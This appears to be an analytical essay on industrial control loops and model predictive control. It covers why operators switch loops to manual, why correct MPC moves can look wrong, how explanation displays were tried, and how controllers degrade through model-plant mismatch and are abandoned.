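Newer figures are harder to interpret. In August 2026, Control Station's online *Overall Controller Effectiveness (OCE) Calculator*, which refers to data from more than 150 plants, displayed 73.9% for time in normal mode, 68.2% for time not saturated and 65.8% for time with an acceptable error. The company doesn't say whether these are averages or example entries for visitors to overwrite. Rice (2026) gives no percentages in *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line*, also written for Control Station, but calls data from nearly 200 plants "something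 of a wake-up call" because loops that staff thought were fine are often saturated, in the wrong mode or off target.

### Is the fall to 14% real?

Nash compares his 14% with Ender's 30% and concludes that manufacturers have made significant progress. He credits better control systems and better diagnostic tools in control rooms. This is plausible, but his data can't establish it because the two figures use different definitions and samples.

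| Source | Sample | What counts as out of use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blevins | one mill, mid-1980s | not in normal mode at one moment | 35% of loops |
| Ender | projects at hundreds of plants, by 1993 | in manual | over 30% of loops |
| Desborough and Miller | 26,000 loops, about 2000 | manual or saturated for over 30% of the data | 36% of loops |
| Blevins | one petrochemical complex, by 2012 | not in use at one moment | 36% of loops |
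| Nash | 116 monitored plants, 2020 | outside normal mode most of the time | 14% of loops |
| Control Station | over 150 plants, by 2026 | outside normal mode | 26% of time, if this is an average |

The definition matters most when comparing Nash's figure with Honeywell's. A loop that is in manual 40% of the time counts as open under Honeywell's rule but isn't part of Nash's 14%. Adding his "occasional" group raises the figure to 19%. Honeywell also counted saturated loops, which Nash's mode figure leaves out. If the calculator's 68.2% is a real average, outputs are saturated nearly a third of the time, and Honeywell's rule might still give a figure close to 36% today. Nash also measures each loop against its own intended mode, so a startup bypass meant to be in manual doesn't count against the plant.

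The sample probably matters even more. A company that pays for loop monitoring already cares about its loops, and the software helps it fix them. The food company Cargill is an extreme example. Rockwell Automation's *How Cargill Achieves Sustainable Process Optimization* describes how Cargill installed Control Station's software in more than 60 plants, where automatic reports prompt staff to act before a controller ends up in manual. Cargill reports that its controllers now spend more than 95% of the time in normal mode. If many of those plants were among Nash's 116, they could have lowered the average a great deal, but he doesn't name them.

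Honeywell's sample probably came from monitoring customers too, since Desborough and Miller thank the users of its monitoring service. But that service was new, so many of the plants were likely getting their first assessment. Control Station, by contrast, had been in the market since about 2009 and had long-standing customers by 2020. Blevins's petrochemical complex is a useful check because its managers didn't know how little they used their loops until they saw the snapshot, and its result was as bad as Honeywell's.

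Nash's result is also hard to reconcile with his company's newer figure. If 14% of loops were never in normal mode, 5% were out of it half the time and the rest never left it, the average loop would spend 83.5% of its time in normal mode, but the calculator's figure is 73.9%. Perhaps newer customers have worse loops, or the other 81% leave normal mode more often than Nash's categories imply. Control Station (2026) says that its benchmark scores for 2025 came from sites using its own monitoring software, so the newer sample has the same bias as the earlier one, yet its loops appear to spend less time in normal mode.

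Plants that monitor their loops have probably reduced manual operation, but the evidence for the industry as a whole is too weak to show a trend.

Even monitored plants can lose earlier improvements. *New Approach for Control Loop Management and Optimization in Iron-Ore Concentration Plants* describes about 1,000 loops at five plants run by the mining company Vale, where this happened as equipment wore out and operating conditions changed.

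### Why operators choose manual

A sticking valve is one of the best reasons for an operator to switch a loop to manual. Suppose a loop should hold a flow at 100 tonnes an hour, but friction has stuck the valve at a position that gives 98. The loop increases its signal until the force overcomes the friction, and the valve then jumps too far, raising the flow to 102. The loop reduces its signal, but the valve sticks again before jumping back to 98. This cycle, which engineers attribute to static friction or "stiction", can continue indefinitely. On a trend chart, the signal looks like a sawtooth and the flow like a square wave.

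In manual the signal stays constant, so the valve stops jumping and the flow settles, though it may settle at 98 instead of 100. Sullivan recommends switching to manual as a quick test for stiction. An operator who does this is taking the same step an engineer would take to diagnose the fault, but the engineer would then have the valve repaired.

Estimates of stiction's prevalence vary widely. Ender's article cited excessive friction in 11 of 31 valves, all from one system. Desborough and Miller attribute about a third of Honeywell's "fair" and "poor" loops to valve problems, which is about 11% of all loops. Nash found excessive stiction in 5%. Their definitions also differ, so the figures don't show that valves have improved.

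The Engen refinery in Durban, South Africa, could service most of its valves only during shutdowns, which came every two or three years. Engineers there tested the valves on seven problem loops, and all seven failed a common specification for friction and play. But the valve was at fault in only three of the loops, and retuning fixed the other four. An expert who looked only at data from normal operation diagnosed all seven correctly. The test was small, and Honeywell sold this kind of remote diagnosis, but the result suggests that a valve can fail its specification without causing a loop's poor performance.

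Maintenance can even cause the problem. At one Honeywell customer, an emissions team tightened the packing around leaking valves. Weeks later, an operator complained that a loop had become sluggish and was oscillating. The control engineer then asked a technician to loosen the packing.

Poor tuning can produce similar oscillations, or make a loop so slow that the operator loses patience. Nash found that 20% of controllers needed retuning and another 25% had only fair tuning. Sullivan cautions that people often blame tuning when the fault is elsewhere, such as in an unreliable instrument or a controller configured to push the valve the wrong way.

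Tuning that works at one production rate can also fail at another. When a heater warms a liquid, the temperature rise is

$$\Delta T=\frac{Q}{F c_p}$$

where $Q$ is the heat supplied, $F$ the flow and $c_p$ the liquid's heat capacity. If the flow drops to 70% of its usual rate, the same change in heat moves the temperature $1/0.7$, or 1.43, times as far. A loop with unchanged tuning then reacts 43% more strongly than its engineer intended, and may start to oscillate. The furnaces in ethylene plants are a harder case. In normal operation the reaction inside the tubes absorbs heat, but when operators burn off the carbon deposits it releases heat, so the same change in fuel has quite a different effect. A controller can adjust its own tuning for such changes, but only if somebody has set it up to do so.

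Operators also tend to take over critical or dangerous loops near a limit, according to Nash, and many say they feel safer in control. They have some technical grounds for this. Once a valve is fully open, the loop can't increase the flow any further, and Blevins notes that a standard PID controller can be slow to recover after a long time at a limit. In his example, a valve controls the water sprayed to cool a boiler's steam. When the boiler's load falls, the valve has to start closing before the steam gets too cold. Taking over loops near their limits is awkward for MPC, which is meant to run close to them.

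A few bad loops can account for much of the manual work. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress* describes a distillation line at ISP Marl, a German chemical plant, where in 2013 each operator switched loops between automatic and manual about 65 times a day. The average at comparable plants was about 40, and the best quarter had 10 or fewer. A handful of loops caused between a quarter and a third of all interventions, partly because the weather affected how well the columns' air coolers worked. Engineers retuned the loops and added the outdoor temperature to the control scheme, and the plant became much steadier. Yokogawa doesn't say how often operators switched modes afterwards.

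Most plants have too few engineers to give every loop this much attention. In a Honeywell survey of 18 sites, the average control engineer was responsible for 332 PID loops.

### A tuning change on the night shift

Desborough and Miller describe a hypothetical case, which they call typical, to show how one operator's sensible change can lead another to choose manual. At night the air is cooler, so cooling water limits the plant less and the operator runs the plant at maximum throughput. One loop doesn't perform well under these conditions, so the operator changes its gain, which sets how strongly it reacts to an error.

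The day operator doesn't hear about the change and is trying to save energy instead. Alarms keep warning that the loop's measurement is changing too fast. After acknowledging several of them, the operator puts the loop in manual. The alarms stop, but the plant uses more energy, and the operator has to adjust the loop by hand for the rest of the shift, leaving less time for other work.

Both operators acted reasonably on what they knew. A survey would show only that the loop was in manual, so an engineer might conclude that the day operator distrusts automation or that the valve is sticking. To find the real cause, the engineer would have to connect the gain change, the alarms, the switch to manual and the plant's change of goal. Most control systems log the first three, but someone still has to check the night shift's entries to explain what happened during the day.

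## Why a correct move can look wrong to an operator

A PID loop is easy to follow because it ties one handle to one variable. If a temperature is low, the loop adds steam, and the operator can soon see whether it worked. *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators* (Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues, 2016) attributes operators' wide acceptance of such loops to this clear relation between cause and effect. After years of working with these loops, an operator expects each variable to have its own handle, and expects the handle to stop moving once the variable is on target.

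MPC breaks both expectations. When ethane rises in the bottom product at Kårstø, the controller raises the reflux as well as the temperature, even if the top product, which reflux normally controls, is on target. An operator who pairs reflux with the top product sees no reason for the reflux to change.

In *Understanding your user*, ABB researchers Husøy, Enkerud and Graven (2013) describe visits to an offshore rig, three gas plants and a refinery in Norway and India, where two or three observers spent three or four days in each control room. Several times they saw operators who were clearly uncomfortable with the MPC's course of action switch to manual, steer the process to a more stable state and then hand it back to the MPC. The article doesn't say whether the controller's moves were wrong or only looked wrong, and an observer in the room might not have been able to tell.

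### A dryer that seems to overshoot

*Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with the dryer of a paper machine. The paper passes over steam-heated cylinders, through a size press, which typically applies starch, and then over more heated cylinders before it reaches the reel. The steam pressure in dryer section 4 controls the moisture at the size press, and the pressure in section 5 controls the moisture at the reel. In the example, a disturbance makes the paper too wet at both points.

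A simplified version with invented numbers shows what happens next. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the excess moisture at the size press and the reel, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the extra steam pressure in sections 4 and 5:

$$y_1 = 2-u_1,\qquad y_2 = 2-0.5\,u_1-u_2,\qquad u_2\le 0.5$$

Extra steam in section 4 dries the paper at both the size press and the reel, though only half as much at the reel. Extra steam in section 5 doesn't affect moisture at the size press, because the paper passes the size press before it reaches section 5.

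With two single loops, the first raises $u_1$ to 2, which brings $y_1$ to zero. The second would need $u_2 = 1$ to bring $y_2$, at the reel, to zero, but $u_2$ can't go above 0.5, which leaves $y_2$ at 0.5. The first loop could help, but it receives no measurement from the reel.

An MPC controller that gives both errors equal weight minimizes $y_1^2+y_2^2$. With $u_2$ at its limit, this is

$$J=(2-u_1)^2+(1.5-0.5\,u_1)^2$$

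Setting the derivative to zero gives $2.5\,u_1=5.5$, so $u_1=2.2$. The size press ends up 0.2 too dry and the reel 0.4 too wet. The sum of squared errors falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

| Control | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Size press error | Reel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two single loops | 2.00 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| MPC, equal weights | 2.20 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| MPC, size press weighted ten times as much | 2.02 | 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
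| MPC, reel weighted ten times as much | 2.71 | 0.5 | −0.71 | 0.14 |

On the size press trend, this move looks like a mistake because the controller kept adding steam after $u_1$ reached 2, when the moisture was already on target. Forbes and colleagues expect some operators to understand the move immediately but many not to, and say that someone used to single loops may think the controller has overreacted. Their judgement comes from practice rather than a test, but it is easy to believe. They also note that this system has only two inputs and two outputs, and that larger ones are much harder to explain.

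Whether the move is right depends on the weights. If overdried paper takes up the starch badly, an error at the size press may do far more harm than one at the reel. Equal weights would then be wrong, and an operator who objected would have found a fault in the design.

The obvious way to stop the overshoot is to set a high limit of 2 on $u_1$. This clamp brings back the single-loop result, in which the size press returns to target but the reel gets worse, perhaps on a screen the operator isn't watching. It would be better to look for more steam in section 5, because if $u_2$ could rise to 1, the controller would bring $u_1$ back to 2 by itself and both errors would disappear.

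### Other moves that surprise operators

The controller can move the same handle differently from one day to the next, depending on which constraints are active. Suppose reel moisture rises by another 0.5. If section 5 has steam to spare, the controller corrects the rise with $u_2$ and leaves $u_1$ where it is. If $u_2$ is at its limit, the controller raises $u_1$ by 0.2 instead. An operator who has watched the first response for months has no reason to expect the second.

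A handle can even move in the opposite direction from the one experience suggests. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, explain this with the gain matrix, which lists how far each MV eventually moves each CV. Suppose one unit of MV1 raises both CV1 and CV2 by 1, while one unit of MV2 raises CV1 by 2 and CV2 by 1. An operator who raises MV2 by hand sees CV2 go up. But if CV1 is at its high limit, the controller has to lower MV1 by 2 for every unit it adds to MV2, and that lowers CV2 by 2. The net effect of MV2 on CV2 is

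$$K'_{22}=K_{22}-K_{21}K_{11}^{-1}K_{12}=1-(1)(1)(2)=-1$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the effect of MV $j$ on CV $i$. To raise CV2, the controller therefore has to lower MV2. Engineers call this calculation pivoting, and they spend a lot of time during design checking the results for undesirable moves. They have good reason to, because when the two terms nearly cancel, a small error in one gain can produce a reversal that doesn't exist in the plant.

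Clamps also cause reversals. In another example from Elnawawi and colleagues, tightening the limits of one CV moves the economic optimum so far that the best move for an MV changes sign. On a real unit, the controller could start to cut the feed because of a forgotten clamp, set days or weeks earlier because of a faulty instrument, and the operator on shift would see only the feed going down.

When an operator drops a variable, the controller optimizes again with the ones that remain, which can move a different part of the machine. If the reel's moisture gauge fails and the operator drops $y_2$, overdrying at the size press no longer serves a purpose, so the controller lowers $u_1$ from 2.2 to 2. If the optimizer includes a price for steam, $u_2$ may also fall to its low limit, because nothing in the calculation now requires steam in section 5. If the operator drops $y_1$ instead, $u_1$ rises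 to 3 and the size press ends up one unit too dry.

Forbes and colleagues note that a large controller is more likely to make unexpected moves like this, and that operators may question even the correct ones. They suggest considering several smaller controllers, which operators can understand more easily and switch off separately. Splitting the dryer between two independent controllers would remove the puzzling overshoot, but it would also bring back the reel error of 0.5, because the overshoot was how coordination prevented that error.

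Some processes first respond in the wrong direction, which engineers call inverse response. Adding cold feedwater to a boiler can collapse steam bubbles in the drum, so the level falls before it rises. Suppose a move has a fast effect of −0.5 with a time constant of one minute and a slow effect of +1.5 with a time constant of ten minutes. The variable stays below its starting value for about four minutes and eventually settles one unit above it. A controller whose model includes this behavior will wait. An operator watching for the first two minutes sees what looks like good evidence that the controller is making things worse, and reversing the move then cancels a correction that would have worked.

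A controller may also act before anything is visibly wrong. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse with an upper limit of 25 °C. The temperature is 22 °C, but strong sun is forecast and the model predicts 28 °C three steps ahead without cooling, so the controller starts cooling now. Similarly, the controller at Kårstø can respond to a change in the measured feed rate before either purity changes.

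Economic pushing is probably what surprises operators most often. Elnawawi and colleagues write that a human would find it very difficult to hold a plant at five or ten limits at once. The optimizer moves the plant toward such a point, so an operator may see a steady process start drifting toward a limit with no disturbance to explain it. This earns money, but it also uses up room that the operator might have wanted to keep for the next upset. Knowing an MV's price isn't always enough to predict which way the MV will move, because the optimizer may reduce an MV that it would normally maximize if doing so makes room for something more valuable.

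### What tables of numbers left out

In the late 1990s, a group that included Honeywell researchers studied what operators needed in order to supervise MPC. They used cognitive task analysis, a method for working out what people must notice, remember and decide in a job. They found that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002, *The MPC elucidator*).

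Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* reproduce one of these pages, for the regenerator temperature of a catalytic cracker. The current value is 579.3, the predicted settling value is 581.36, and the limits are 400 and 600. These numbers are mixed in with more than twenty other entries, many of them tuning settings. One entry is a linear objective coefficient of −1.00, which means that the controller is set to maximize the temperature. An operator who doesn't know this code wouldn't know why the temperature was rising, and even one who does can't tell from this page why it will stop at 581 when the limit is 600. Another constraint is presumably holding it back, but the operator would have to look through other pages to find out which one.

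Three members of the group, Guerlain, Jamieson and Bullemer (2005), describe the difficulties in more detail in a patent, *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same*. Operators had to read each value and its limits as text and work out for themselves how close the value was to its limits. Trend charts took up so much of the screen that operators often had to open them one at a time, which made it hard to compare variables. The software included a gain matrix, which someone would need to trace an odd move back to its cause, but mostly engineers used it. To change a limit, the operator had to go to a separate screen or text field.

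The redesign replaced the numbers with a small gauge for each variable. Long lines across the gauge mark the limits that engineers set, shorter lines between them mark the operator's limits, and a circle marks the current value. The circle changes color and position as the value approaches or crosses a limit. Other symbols show whether the controller is maximizing the variable, minimizing it or returning it to a resting value, and whether a valve has no travel left. The gauges also appear along the edges of the gain matrix, so an operator can see which MVs affect a problem CV and which of them still have room to move.

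These gauges would have made both earlier problems easier to see. In the dryer example, $u_2$ would be at its upper line, and the matrix would show that $u_1$ also affects the reel. A clamp would appear as two short lines close together inside a wide pair of long ones. An engineer needs to compare these two pairs when measuring effective utilization.

There is little evidence that operators did better with the new displays. Guerlain and colleagues conclude that good interface design can greatly reduce the complexity of working with advanced automation and can improve understanding of how it works. But in their summary they describe the work as a design case study and give no number of participants, and no error rates or times comparing the old and new displays. The task analysis is good evidence that the old displays were inadequate, but it can't show how much the new ones helped or whether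 operators kept the controller on for longer.

Elnawawi and colleagues, after talking to contacts in industry, write that plants didn't adopt the Elucidator as widely as expected, and that many of the same problems remain in commercial products two decades later. They don't explain why. One of them worked at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, where the controller for the catalytic cracker has more than 100 variables. Each variable has a measurement, a target and two limits, so somebody may have to search over 400 trends during an abnormal situation. The team developed interactive heatmaps of the gain matrix that let users filter and reorder the variables, and tried them on industrial cases by following an engineer's usual steps. An operator with two minutes and several alarms to deal with may need something simpler.

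But simpler displays can leave out too much. *Visualizing Industrial Multivariable Control Constraints In Operations* warns that a dedicated graphic of the active constraints isn't always enough to explain what a controller is doing, because the constraints interact. It proposes a single plot with the values, setpoints and limits of all the MVs and CVs side by side. This plot would show that $u_2$ is at its limit and $y_1$ is below target, but a reader would still have to know that one causes the other.

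### Simulated plants for testing operators

Giving operators the same plant and disturbances but different displays would provide better evidence. Lindscheid and colleagues built a laboratory for such experiments, with a simulated chemical process under nonlinear MPC, a mock control room and an editor for quickly making new screens. Their summary reports no results from operators.

Ranjan and Kaisare, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, built another testbed. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions* (2020) describes their simulation of two cooled reactors and a heated separator, with some of the material recycled. The reactors turn A into the desired product, B, but if they run too hot, B turns into an unwanted product, C. The process has nine measurements and nine valves. PI loops (PID loops without the derivative term) hold the temperatures, and the MPC adjusts their setpoints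 to control how much B the plant makes.

Correct moves can easily look wrong in this plant because a higher reactor temperature speeds up both the reaction that makes B and the one that destroys it, and the recycle carries the effects of a change in one vessel back to another. The researchers can also add disturbances and failures to create cases where the operator should override the controller. An experiment needs these cases because, without them, a display that led operators never to intervene would get a perfect score.

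The software logs every keystroke and mouse movement, and researchers can add eye trackers and sensors that record brain activity. These data could distinguish operators who looked at the active limit and still switched the controller off, who may need a better explanation, from those who never found the limit and may need a better screen. The MPC page is a table like those Guerlain and colleagues criticized, so it would be a useful baseline for a comparison with graphical displays.

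Ranjan and Kaisare promise observations of how different people interact with the system, but their summary gives neither the number of participants nor any findings, so it can't support a claim that a particular display increases trust or makes operators less likely to switch off the controller. *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, a later paper by Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan at the same institute, proposes a method of explanation meant to increase operators' trust in MPC.

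### Explaining a move in words

An explanation in words could save the operator from searching for the cause. The method of Naagarajan and colleagues starts with the optimization. For each constraint, the solver can report a multiplier, the rate at which the cost would fall if the limit were slightly looser. A constraint that is not at its limit has a multiplier of zero. In the dryer example, the multiplier for the limit on $u_2$ is 0.8, so that limit forces the trade-off.

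The software then solves the problem again to check whether a limit would be broken without the move. It adds information from an expert-drawn map of physical causes and from patterns in past data. A language model turns the result into sentences but doesn't do the reasoning. In one example, a greenhouse controller turns on the heating at 05:30. LIME, a general-purpose explanation method, attributes this to low temperatures inside and outside. The new method's explanation is that the outside temperature will fall to 5 °C and that, without heating, the inside would reach 17.5 °C by 10:30, below the 18 °C minimum.

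The method scored 0.478 for the greenhouse and LIME scored 0.311, on a scale where 1 is a fully correct explanation. The difference was smaller on data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant often used as a benchmark, where the method scored 0.406 and LIME scored 0.356. The method's score reached about 0.88 after the researchers tuned its thresholds for a particular application. Experts rated the explanations 3.43 out of 5 for clarity and 3.08 for usefulness, and they often disagreed with one another. Naagarajan and colleagues leave tests of whether the explanations improve operators' decisions in live plants to future work.

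This method needs access to the optimization problem, which commercial MPC products often don't expose. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, avoid that requirement by approximating a controller's behavior with if-then rules. A language model then interprets the rules for the user and answers questions. This could work for more types of controller, but the rules are only an approximation and could be least accurate in rare conditions, when an operator is most likely to ask for an explanation.

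### Telling a correct surprise from a faulty one

Boder points out that when a controller moves a combination of variables that operators dislike, the move may be correct, or the controller may lack information they have, such as which handle to move first. Operators need a way to tell which is the case, and an explanation based on the controller's own model doesn't provide one, because a wrong model produces an equally convincing explanation.

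Suppose the dryer model is wrong about one thing, and extra steam in section 4 has no effect at the reel. The size press is on target, the reel is 0.5 too wet, and $u_2$ is at its limit. The controller raises $u_1$ from 2 to 2.2, exactly as before, and predicts that the reel error will fall to 0.4, but the error stays at 0.5. The controller treats the difference as a new disturbance and raises $u_1$ to 2.24, and $u_1$ eventually settles at 2.25. The size press is now 0.25 too dry, and the reel is still 0.5 too wet.

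At the first move, the correct controller and the faulty one look identical, and they differ only later, when the reel moisture either falls or doesn't. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the predicted values, which helps, but the display also has to keep the old predictions. The controller corrects its forecast at every cycle, so the newest curve always starts at the current measurement, even if earlier forecasts were wrong. An operator would learn more from seeing the forecast made an hour ago plotted against the measurements since then.

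Even a forecast that comes true doesn't prove that the move was good. Different faults leave different evidence:

| Reason for the surprising move | Does the forecast come true? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Correct trade-off | usually | an active limit that explains the move |
| Wrong or missing model | often not | the old forecast against the measurement |
| Faulty sensor | may appear to | a second instrument or a laboratory sample |
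| Forgotten clamp | usually | operator limits against engineering limits |
| Wrong prices or weights | usually | the current production plan |
| Missing constraint | usually | equipment outside the controller's variables |

Displays can help most with the forgotten clamp and the wrong model, because the control system already has the necessary data. Even then, the check takes time. If the reel needs twenty minutes to respond, the operator has to decide whether to leave the controller on that long, and another disturbance may confuse the result. Husøy and colleagues note that operators may struggle to understand even a state-of-the-art interface, and so may prefer to solve the problem in manual mode.

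A more persuasive display could also be harmful. Forbes and colleagues describe some operators who switch the controller off whenever they don't understand it and others who hand over all responsibility to it. Naagarajan and colleagues warn that their own method could give misleading explanations during sensor faults. An operator who accepts a fluent explanation of a bad move is worse off than one who gets no explanation and checks the instrument. Experiments on trust have measured how people's reliance changes after such errors.

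A missing constraint is the hardest case because nothing on the controller's screens will look wrong. The Kårstø column had no instrument to measure the pressure drop across its trays. If the controller raised the heat and reflux until the column began to flood, the gauges could show every variable within its limits and the explanation could be fully accurate. An operator who had seen the column flood before might still recognize the combination of heat and reflux and reduce the heat.

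## How a commissioned controller deteriorates and is abandoned

A controller that works well at first usually gets worse with age. Campos, Teixeira and colleagues write in *Challenges and problems with advanced control and optimization technologies* that this decline is well known at the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, and that operators eventually turn MPC off if nobody maintains it. The paper attributes the decline to fouled equipment, changes in feed quality, new production goals, faulty instruments and inferentials, and a shortage of qualified staff.

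A furnace heats 100 tonnes of oil an hour for a distillation column, which separates it into products. When engineers commission the MPC, the plant can sell everything it makes, so they set the controller to maximize the feed rate within the equipment's limits. Darby and colleagues write that commissioning typically takes two to three weeks, and that some combinations of constraints occur only at certain times of year. If the engineers finish in January, they won't have seen how the controller performs in August, when warm cooling water limits the column. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008), by Patwardhan and McIntyre of the monitoring company Matrikon, notes that a poor model may not matter until a constraint becomes active for the first time.

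### How the model stops matching the plant

Model-plant mismatch is the gap between the controller's model and how the plant now behaves. Something as simple as a fouled heat exchanger can cause it, according to Shook's article in *Oil & Gas Journal*. *Model Life Extension for Continuous Process* (2023) adds that if material starts taking longer to move through the process, engineers may have to change the controller's horizons as well as its model.

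In the example, demand falls and the plant cuts the feed to 50 tonnes an hour. As in the earlier heater example, the temperature becomes more sensitive to heat, so the gain, or the effect of each extra unit of fuel, doubles. Call the true gain $K$ and the modelled gain $\hat K$. To remove a temperature error $e_n$ in one move, the controller changes the fuel by $-e_n/\hat K$. The temperature actually moves by $-Ke_n/\hat K$, so the next error is

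$$e_{n+1}=\left(1-\frac{K}{\hat K}\right)e_n$$

If the oil is 4 °C too hot, the controller cuts the fuel by the amount that, according to the model, will cool it by 4 °C. The oil instead cools by 8 °C and is now 4 °C too cold. The next move makes it 4 °C too hot again, and the cycle continues indefinitely.

| True gain ÷ modelled gain | Error at start | After 1 move | After 2 moves | After 3 moves |
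|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4 °C | +2 °C | +1 °C | +0.5 °C |
| 1 | +4 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | +4 °C | −2 °C | +1 °C | −0.5 °C |
| 2 | +4 °C | −4 °C | +4 °C | −4 °C |
| −0.5 | +4 °C | +6 °C | +9 °C | +13.5 °C |

This assumes that the temperature settles between moves and that each move is sized to remove the whole error at once. Real controllers usually make smaller corrections. If the engineers halve every correction, the doubled gain does no harm, but the controller will be slow when the plant returns to full rate. Kano and Ogawa write in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* that MPC can stay stable even with errors of about 50% in the model's parameters. This is consistent with the table, where the error shrinks when the true gain is 50% above or below the modelled one.

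The last row is more dangerous because the true gain has the opposite sign, so smaller moves would only make the error grow more slowly. The gain can change sign in ore-grinding mills, where adding material raises throughput up to a peak and then lowers it, and a change in the ore can shift that peak. *Model-plant mismatch diagnosis using plant model ratios for a grinding mill circuit* (Mittermaier, le Roux and Craig, 2025) calls mismatch one of the main obstacles to the long-term use of MPC on these mills, most of which still run on PID control.

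Smaller moves also can't correct errors in the ratios between gains, which the controller uses to coordinate its MVs. Suppose one unit of either of two MVs raises both of two CVs by 1, so the two MVs have the same effect. If the model puts one of the four gains at 1.05, the optimizer calculates that it can raise one CV by 1 and hold the other constant by moving one MV up by 20 and the other down by 20. The operator sees the two MVs move far in opposite directions while their effects on the plant cancel out. Darby and colleagues warn that this problem tends to get worse as controllers get larger, and that tuning can't make up for a poor model.

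### Wrong measurements and old prices

The model in an inferential also becomes less accurate over time. At a Showa Denko ethylene plant in Oita, Japan, the MPC on a gasoline column had a constraint on aromatic compounds, which the laboratory usually measured only once a day. Kano and Ogawa describe a 300-day test of two inferentials for this column. The first updated itself with every laboratory result but still developed a lasting bias after a compressor's pressure changed around day 100. The second built a new model for each estimate from similar past data. Its typical error was 0.90 percentage points, compared with 1.33 for the first.

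The analyzer can also be wrong. Suppose the impurity in a product rises from 1.2% to 1.6%, but a blocked sample line keeps the analyzer at 1.2%. The inferential correctly estimates 1.6%. If the software corrects the estimate to match the analyzer, it subtracts 0.4 percentage points, leaving both values at the incorrect 1.2%. Kano and Ogawa write that plants commonly assume the estimate is at fault in such cases.

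The controller's economic goals can also go out of date. After demand falls, the owner of the example plant wants to save fuel, but the controller will keep pushing feed above what the plant needs unless someone changes the prices in the optimizer. The operator sensibly clamps the feed at 50 tonnes an hour. Entering the new prices may not fix the problem. Shook points out that a plant minimizing its costs runs against different constraints, which leaves different MVs free to move. The engineers may never have tuned the controller for that combination, and may have to recommission or even redesign it.

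### From a clamp to a forgotten controller

According to Shook, the engineer who commissioned the controller has probably moved on by this time, often with little or no handover and inadequate documentation. Forbes and colleagues write that a non-expert often has to update the models, and that difficult software can make that person reluctant to do it as often as necessary. Even finding the faulty model is a lot of work. Patwardhan and McIntyre show a controller for a crude oil column with 40 MVs and 94 CVs, which makes 3,760 pairs to consider, although many of them may have no model. Shook estimates that diagnosing a large controller can take days or weeks.

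Meanwhile the furnace temperature is still cycling. An operator clamps the fuel flow and the cycling stops, so the clamp seems to have been the right fix. But the controller now can't correct the temperature properly when the feed changes. The next operator sees that the controller is doing little and performing badly, and switches it off.

*Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013), a refinery conference presentation, describes how plants often abandon a controller after commissioning it. Operators return to their old habits, sometimes after an incident that people unfairly blame on the controller. Engineers get busy with other work and stop checking whether anyone uses it, and eventually everyone forgets it exists. The presentation promotes remote monitoring and doesn't count cases, but the sequence is plausible.

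A controller that is off makes no bad moves, so operators have nothing to complain about, and someone will notice the problem only if they still check its service factor. The loss is also hard to demonstrate because, as Forbes and colleagues note, the plant has often changed so much after a few years that its performance before MPC is no longer a valid baseline. The mismatch between the model and the plant may keep growing while the controller is off, which makes it riskier to switch back on. Shook writes that within five years there is often a new project that closely resembles the original.

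Large controllers are more vulnerable because operators tend to switch off the whole controller because of one fault. Suppose a unit has ten sections, and each has a fault serious enough to justify switching off 5% of the time, independently of the others. A single controller for the whole unit will be on only 60% of the time, while separate controllers for each section will each be on 95% of the time. But separate controllers don't coordinate the sections as well. Darby and colleagues would consider a single controller where the goal is to maximize feed and a downstream column might flood. They suggest that plants with few engineers start with smaller controllers and merge them as the staff gain experience.

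A large controller can last if the plant has the people to look after it. Mitsubishi Chemical's ethylene plant at Mizushima had an MPC application with 283 MVs and 603 CVs, which Qin and Badgwell considered the largest in the world. Engineers described it in 1994, and Kano and Ogawa show it running in July 2001. The company had trained 15 of its own control engineers for such projects, and Kano and Ogawa, one of whom had worked there for many years, call this the key to success.

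### How often the model is to blame

The best-known evidence on maintenance problems is a 2009 survey of Japanese companies, which Kano and Ogawa report. It covered 305 MPC applications:

| Main problem in maintaining MPC | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Passing on engineering know-how | 44% |
| Responding to deterioration in performance | 33% |
| Educating operators | 7% |
| Difficulty in tuning | 7% |
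| Other | 9% |

Forbes and colleagues cite the 33% as a share of MPC users, but the percentages add up to 100, so they are more likely shares of the answers. The sample was also small. Only 19 companies answered a related question about linear MPC, and three of them didn't use it. The respondents were control engineers, who may not see operators' education as the main problem even where operators would. "Responding to deterioration" also doesn't specify what had deteriorated. The most common answers to a more general question about MPC's problems were low robustness to model error, at 26%, and difficulty in tuning, at 23%.

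In April 1998 Honeywell visited eight customer sites around the world and interviewed more than twenty managers, control engineers and instrument technicians, but apparently no operators. According to Desborough and Miller's summary, these customers attributed most MPC problems to "operability" rather than to mismatch or tuning. Desborough and Miller don't define the word, which could refer to equipment that can't run the way the controller requires, or to the way operators use the controller. The second reading fits their remark that, in many users' experience, MPC performance depends more on how operators set the limits than on how much the variables fluctuate.

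Other accounts give the model as the main cause. Mipac, which sells controller repairs, writes that when someone investigates a disabled controller at a mineral processing site, the reason is "almost always" that the model has drifted and nobody on site can retune it. That explanation combines model drift with a staffing problem.

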